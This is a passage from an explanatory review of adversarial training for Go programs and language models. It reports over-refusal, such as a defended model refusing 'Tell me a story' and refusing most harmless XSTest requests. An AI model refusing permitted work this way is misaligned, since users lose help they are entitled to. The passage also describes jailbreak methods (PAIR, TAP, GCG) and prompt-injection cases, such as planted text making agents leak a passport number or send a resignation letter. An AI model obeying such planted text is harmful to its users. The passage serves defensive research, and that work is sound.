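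The Korean journalist 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost his first game against KataGo and won the next two. Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He won the second game through ordinary good play, simplifying the position and protecting his lead.

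A month later Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can beat the best programs by deliberately playing badly, even after giving them a nine-stone handicap. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user-uploaded post on the news site 凤凰网, reports his claim. It describes messy moves that lead the program along until it loses, which sounds like a cyclic attack. But the post contains no game records and treats the program as AlphaGo, so it is weak evidence about KataGo's current networks.

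### From Go to language

Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is this difficult in Go, it will probably be harder in open-ended settings. But language models have an advantage over KataGo because a designer can tell them the general rule in words. How much that helps is uncertain, since instructions shifted response bias more than discernment in the experiments by Gupta and Tanwisuth described in the opening section.

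For language models, the closest equivalent to a fresh adversary is an automated attack that adapts to the finished defender. Paulus and colleagues ran three such attacks, PAIR, TAP and GCG, against their Qwen models, along with the attacker they had trained in AdvGame. PAIR and TAP repeatedly revise a request in readable language, while GCG adds a string of characters, often gibberish, that it optimizes against the model. The table gives attack success rates.

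| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |

AdvGame's defender improved against every attack, including kinds it had not practised on, so the training carried over better than the Go results might suggest. The defender was far more resistant than Self-RedTeam's to readable attacks but no better against GCG. Training on a wider mixture of attacks might help. These tests were also milder than the one in Go, because none of the three automated attacks involved training a new attacker against the finished defender for hundreds of GPU-days. Like measured exploitability, the attack success rates are lower bounds on what a determined attacker could achieve.

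An attacker's success also depends on its access to the defender. The Go adversaries could query the defender's network while they played. When the atari adversary played without search, it won only 13% of games against the nine-round defender. An outsider attacking a commercial chatbot may have less access but can usually try again. If an attack succeeds 4% of the time and each attempt is independent, 17 attempts give an even chance of at least one success.

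A company that runs a chatbot can watch for repeated attempts and block the user, or keep updating the model while attackers are still learning. Tseng and colleagues suggest the second approach for Go. Developers can also limit what a successful attack achieves. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests AI agents against attackers that adapt to each defence. The most robust systems in its tests restrict where an agent may get the inputs for its tools instead of trying to recognize malicious text.

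## Language models trained on wider mixtures of attacks

AdvGRPO's attackers settled on a few framings, and Go programs trained against one kind of ring lost to a new kind. An obvious remedy is to train against many kinds of attack. Several teams have tried this with language models since 2024, when a prominent defence turned out to have learned something much narrower than its designers intended.

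### A model that refused to tell a story

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the defence, called R2D2, in 2024 along with the HarmBench benchmark. They used it to train a small open model, Zephyr-7B, against GCG's optimized strings of characters, which the program kept updating during training. The loss has three parts, each averaged over its own examples:

$$\begin{aligned} L = {} & \log P(\text{harmful reply} \mid \text{attacked request}) \\ & - \log P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{attacked request}) \\ & - \log P(\text{good reply} \mid \text{ordinary request}) \end{aligned}$$

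Minimizing the loss makes harmful replies less likely and refusals more likely under attack, while the last term preserves ordinary helpfulness. Mazeika and colleagues found that the model could end up refusing everything without that term.

The last term worked less well than it seemed to. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues found in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It likewise refused harmful requests phrased as blunt commands but answered them when they were phrased politely. Most of the harmful requests in the training data were blunt commands, so the model could lower its loss by refusing blunt commands. The ordinary conversations in its training presumably contained too few blunt commands to correct this.

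To measure the problem, Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same grammatical style. The ordinary Zephyr model answered all of them, and the R2D2 model answered 42.5%.

Standard tests had missed this because they measured safety and usefulness under different conditions. Chat models normally receive each message inside a template, a set of hidden markers that show who is speaking. The safety tests used the template, but common tests of knowledge such as MMLU don't. R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above ordinary Zephyr's 60.3%, although it would have refused many harmless requests in a chat.

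Xhonneux and colleagues proposed continuous adversarial training (CAT), a method that needs less computation. It attacks the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each piece of text when it enters the model. Latent adversarial training is similar but alters activations deeper inside the model. CAT used the same collection of harmful requests as R2D2, yet the Zephyr model it produced answered 97.5% of the 40 harmless requests. When another team tested that model on XSTest's 250 harmless requests, it answered only 50.8%. The 40-request test was written to expose one kind of over-refusal and may have missed others.

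### MixAT: rewritten requests and altered embeddings

That other team was Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), whose method, *MixAT*, combines two kinds of practice. Altering embeddings is fast, but most altered embeddings don't correspond to any real text, and models trained on them remain vulnerable to rewording. Training on rewritten requests helps with rewording but does little against optimized strings. MixAT therefore alters the embeddings of requests that a program has already rewritten. If $R(x)$ is the set of rewritten versions of a harmful request $x$, the attacker may use any point in

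$$\{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon\,\}$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the embeddings and $\epsilon$ limits its size. In Mądry and colleagues' work on images, every alteration started from the original picture. Here, half of the training batches start from a rewritten request and half from the plain one.

Dékány and colleagues tested each model with 40 harmful requests, sent plainly and under six kinds of attack. They counted a request as a failure if the model gave a harmful reply to any version of it. The table compares the percentage of failures with the percentage of XSTest's harmless requests that each model answered.

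| Model | Lost: no extra training | Altered embeddings only (CAT) | Rewritten requests only | MixAT | Answered: no extra training | CAT | Rewritten only | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100.0 | 67.5 | 77.5 | 15.0 | 98.8 | 50.0 | 94.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 90.0 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 25.0 | 98.0 | 48.4 | 84.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100.0 | 92.5 | 85.0 | 15.0 | 99.2 | 52.4 | 71.6 | 40.4 |
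| Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 7.5 | 98.8 | 42.0 | 92.0 | 47.2 |

The combination protected the models far better than either part alone. Two models answered more harmless requests than they did with CAT and two answered fewer, so the extra resistance did not come just from refusing more. R2D2 was trained narrowly against GCG. On the same tests, GCG never succeeded against it, but rewritten requests succeeded 65% of the time, and it answered only 33.6% of XSTest requests.

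Models trained with MixAT do, though, refuse more harmless requests than ordinary models. After training, three of the four models refused more than half of XSTest's harmless requests. The altered embeddings seem to cause most of these refusals, since models trained only on rewritten requests still answered 72–94%. One possible reason is that a harmless question about killing a computer process lies close to a harmful one in the model's embeddings, so teaching the model to refuse everything near the harmful request may also teach it to refuse the harmless one.

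Dékány and colleagues summarize their results as attacks succeeding on under 20% of requests with MixAT, against over 50% with earlier defences. Neither figure holds for Llama3-8B, where attacks succeeded on 25% of requests with MixAT and 40% with a publicly released model that had gone through latent adversarial training. The released model also answered 63.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 40.0% for MixAT. MixAT therefore stopped six more of the 40 harmful requests but refused 59 more of the 250 harmless ones, so it is hard to say that it was better at telling them apart. However, Dékány and colleagues could not reproduce the released model's resistance with its makers' code.

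Training worked less well when the program put rewritten requests and altered embeddings in separate batches. Attacks then succeeded on more harmful requests, and the models answered fewer harmless ones, for both Zephyr and Llama3-8B. Attacks also need to be updated as the model changes during training. When the program generated all its attacks against the original model before training began, the share of requests on which attacks succeeded rose from 25% to 52.5% for Llama3-8B and doubled for Zephyr. This agrees with Wallace and colleagues' finding that training against an attacker that keeps learning works better than training against a fixed one.

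GCG remained MixAT's main weakness. Using GCG attacks for 10% of the practice cut the share of requests on which an attack succeeded to 7.5% for Zephyr, 15% for Llama3-8B and 5% for Qwen2.5-14B. Zephyr then answered only 56.4% of XSTest, but the other two models answered slightly more than before. The extra attacks raised Zephyr's training time on one GPU from about two hours to 16.

A designer can also change the balance between resistance and usefulness after training. MixAT trains a small adapter, and Dékány and colleagues multiplied the adapter's weights by numbers from 0 to 1.5. Larger multipliers made the model more resistant and, above 1, much more likely to refuse. Multipliers between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the resistance with little loss of usefulness. A designer can therefore correct a model that refuses too often by scaling down its adapter, without more training.

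### Requests that people might plausibly write

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) think that researchers have focused too much on making each attack stronger. A model may resist an elaborate attack and still answer the same request in another language, because its training covered so little of what people might write.

Hu and colleagues' method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model to supply more varied requests. Unlike an ordinary language model, which predicts what comes next, a diffusion model learns to fill gaps anywhere in a text, so it can work backwards from a reply to requests that might have produced it. They generated 1,000 candidates for each harmful behaviour and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful replies from the model they wanted to protect. They then applied CAT's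 changes to the embeddings of the resulting 1,600 requests.

They support the method with a theorem. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}$ be the defender's average worst-case loss over the harmful requests that people really write, and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$ the same average over generated requests. If the loss never exceeds $M$ in size, then

$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}} - \mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

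where $\varepsilon$ is the average distance between the real and generated distributions. A faithful generator therefore makes practice a good guide to real use. The theorem doesn't establish that this generator is faithful. It also applies to requests as the generator produces them, whereas Hu and colleagues kept fewer than 2% of them.

After training on the 16 most effective candidates for each behaviour, Llama3-8B resisted 78% of new attacks from the generator. After training on the 16 least effective, it resisted 39% at the same level of helpfulness. With only one effective candidate per behaviour, it resisted 46%. The model can learn from attacks that nearly always succeed because the program supplies a refusal to imitate. Under the group-scored reinforcement learning described earlier, it would learn little from them because it would have to find a refusal by chance.

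Variety helped too. Increasing the number of effective requests per behaviour from one to 16 cut the generator's success rate from 54% to 22%, while the share of harmless requests answered stayed at about 40%.

The main test used 100 harmful requests from a different benchmark. In the table, "generator" is an attack that uses the same method as DAT's training requests, and "other" is the highest success rate among the remaining four tests, one of which repeats the plain request. "Answered" again refers to XSTest, and all figures are percentages.

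| Training | Llama3-8B: generator | Other | Answered | Qwen2.5-14B: generator | Other | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 99 | 66.0 | 99 | 98 | 74.8 |
| CAT | 88 | 13 | 46.4 | 92 | 14 | 54.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 77 | 4 | 45.6 | 75 | 5 | 38.8 |
| Generated requests only | 23 | 88 | 53.6 | – | – | – |
| DAT | 32 | 8 | 46.4 | 14 | 5 | 46.4 |

With DAT, at least one attack worked on 36% of harmful requests for Llama3-8B and 18% for Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 77% and 75% with MixAT. The DAT models also answered at least as many harmless requests, so they were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones on this test.

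All of that advantage comes from the test that used the generator's attack. On the other four tests, DAT did no better overall than MixAT. The result is therefore good evidence that DAT learned to resist the kind of attacker it trained against, including on new harmful requests, but weak evidence that it would resist other kinds. Attacks the generator wrote for Llama3-8B did work on five other models much more often than GCG's did, which suggests they don't rely on a quirk of one model. But the five tests did not include the translations and simple rewordings that motivated the method.

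MixAT's results show that one unfamiliar attack can greatly raise the measured success rate. On Llama3-8B, attacks on the version trained with GCG succeeded for 15% of requests in MixAT's original tests and 77% in these tests, though none of the four other attacks here succeeded more than 4% of the time. DAT has not yet been tested against an attack designed to beat it.

The two teams' figures for harmless requests are not directly comparable, because Llama3-8B answered 98.0% of XSTest before training in one team's tests and 66.0% in the other's. DAT lowered the share of harmless requests answered by about 20 percentage points for Llama3-8B and about 28 for Qwen2.5-14B, relative to each model before training.

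### Practising combinations of skills

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) suggest that new jailbreaks mostly recombine old tricks, which they call adversarial skills. They used a program to extract these skills from 32 attack papers published over two years and reduce them to a compact dictionary. Language models then wrote a readable description of each entry.

Dictionary learning represents each item as a combination of a few entries from a shared list. If $a$ is a numerical description of an attack and $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are the entries, then

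$$a \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i d_i$$

with most of the weights $w_i$ equal to zero. Dabas and colleagues found that a few skills from earlier attacks were enough to describe unseen ones well, and that the descriptions improved as the dictionary covered more skills.

They then trained models on varied combinations of skills instead of on complete attacks from the literature. Fifty skills, for example, would give 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. They report that this substantially improved resistance to unseen attacks, including attacks spread over several turns of conversation, with low rates of over-refusal. Self-RedTeam's practice on single requests, by contrast, transferred poorly to longer conversations. Covering more skills also helped, separately from adding more training examples.

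This idea is attractive because it lets the designer plan variety instead of hoping that an attacker will produce it. The evidence for the underlying hypothesis is weaker than it may appear. Adding entries to a dictionary can hardly make its best description of an attack worse, so some improvement with coverage is almost guaranteed. Researchers also build on one another's papers, which makes published attacks more alike than attacks in general. In Go, the gift attack involved no ring, and no combination of earlier ring attacks would have prepared KataGo for it.

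These teams also define an unseen attack differently. Dékány and colleagues left several published methods out of training, although one of their six attacks rewrites requests the same way the training did. Hu and colleagues changed the harmful requests but kept the method behind their hardest attack. Dabas and colleagues asked how well earlier skills account for attacks outside the dictionary's sources. That is closer to the problem designers face, because they can't train a model on future attacks. Some of the attacks on MixAT and DAT, such as PAIR and GCG, adjust to the defender while working on a request. But neither team trained a new attacker against the finished model, which Tseng and colleagues did in Go.

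### Gemini and instructions hidden in data

Companies that sell AI agents have much larger computing budgets and can build their own attackers, but they publish less about their results. They worry most about prompt injection through the material an agent reads.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist planted instructions. The team wrote scenarios with different tools, conversations and private details, then used automated attacks to find text that made the model leak those details. For each successful attack, they ran the model again with an explicit warning and kept the reply only if it ignored the planted text and carried out the user's original request. They trained Gemini to imitate these replies and also used reinforcement learning against attacks. Because every reply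 it imitated completed the user's request, the model could not learn from these examples that refusing is enough.

In the tests, three automated attackers tried to make Gemini send out a passport number. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table gives attack success rates for Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, without the additional safeguards that Google's products use.

| Attacker | Email, 2.0 | Email, 2.5 | Calendar, 2.0 | Calendar, 2.5 |
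|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success rates fell by 47 percentage points on average. Beam search, which produces random-looking text, almost stopped working, but TAP and the actor-critic attacker, which write ordinary language, remained dangerous. TAP's success with the calendar suggests that resistance did not carry over well to a tool the model had not trained on, though the actor-critic attacker's success rate fell more with the calendar than with email. Shi and colleagues also found that defences tested on fixed attacks generally do worse against attackers that adapt to them.

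Comparing Gemini 2.5 with 2.0 can't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the two models differ in many other ways. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater ability probably made it more vulnerable, since a model that follows instructions better may also be better at following those planted by an attacker. Testing a copy of Gemini 2.5 without the adversarial training would have isolated the effect, but they report no such test.

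In the hardest case, a simple instruction reduced the attack's success more than adversarial training did. Adding a warning after the retrieved text not to reveal private information cut TAP's success rate with the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2% on the trained model. With the same warning, the rate was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which had not been adversarially trained. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the warning could interfere with legitimate requests, such as sending a user's passport number to a travel company.

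The paper cites Gemini's score on a public leaderboard, which matched those of other top models, as evidence that the training did not make the model less useful. The leaderboard score is based on people's votes on chat replies, so it gives little indication of whether the agent became too suspicious of legitimate instructions in a document. A better measure would be how often the agent completes tasks that require following such instructions.

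### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar effort for Atlas, a web browser whose agent can click and type for the user. OpenAI trained a language model by reinforcement learning to attack the agent. Before submitting an attack, this model can test it in a simulator, receive the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise the attack several times. Outsiders don't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI hopes its own attacker will find weaknesses before they do.

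The attacker found strategies that had not come up in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports, and some of them led the agent through dozens or hundreds of harmful steps. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI then trained the agent on the attacks it was failing to resist and released the new model to all Atlas users. It also planned to add techniques seen in real attacks, which should help if its own attacker becomes repetitive.

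The post does not report attack success rates from before or after the training, how often the agent resisted attackers it had not been trained against, or how many legitimate tasks it wrongly refused. The post is a useful description of a working system, but readers can't judge from it how well the system works. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

### The system cards of 2026

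OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra's training against prompt injection extends the GPT-Red approach described in the opening section. On OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 330 tries instead of 18 for an even chance of success. These tests also come from GPT-Red, so the attackers used in training and testing are closely related.

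The jailbreak tests separate the two better. In the fixed collection, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Another test used attackers that adapt over several turns, which OpenAI also kept out of training. In this test, the defender succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts, a much harder standard than an average over single attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests. OpenAI describes the multi-turn attackers as "quite different" from those in training, though attackers built by one company may still miss the same weaknesses.

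OpenAI also reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones. A change in response bias alone can't produce that combination, so Astra's discernment probably improved. It's unclear how much of the improvement came from practice against attackers, because OpenAI also changed other parts of the training, including the data.

OpenAI also trained Astra to shift its response bias by refusing more readily when a user has been flagged as potentially high-risk. This can make sense because, by the base-rate formula, the best threshold for refusing depends on the share of requests that are harmful. Suppose a model has a $d'$ of 3, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and 99% of ordinary users' requests are harmless. The model does best by answering 99.9% of the harmless requests, even though it then also answers about half of the harmful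 ones. If only half of the flagged users' requests are harmless, it does best by answering 93% of their harmless requests and 7% of their harmful ones. In practice, the two kinds of mistake are far from equally bad, and a user whom the system flags by mistake will face more unnecessary refusals, but a single threshold for everybody would serve one of the groups badly.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. This could be because it was more inclined to answer. Safety instructions in the system prompt used on Anthropic's website improved its handling of harmful requests, both single requests and those in longer conversations. Anthropic has since released a newer version, announced in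 *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

For prompt injection, Anthropic's June 2026 system card covers adaptive attackers, outside testers and a live bug bounty. Participants in a bounty choose their own methods and are paid for beating the finished model, so they resemble the fresh adversaries in Go more closely than a company's own attackers do.
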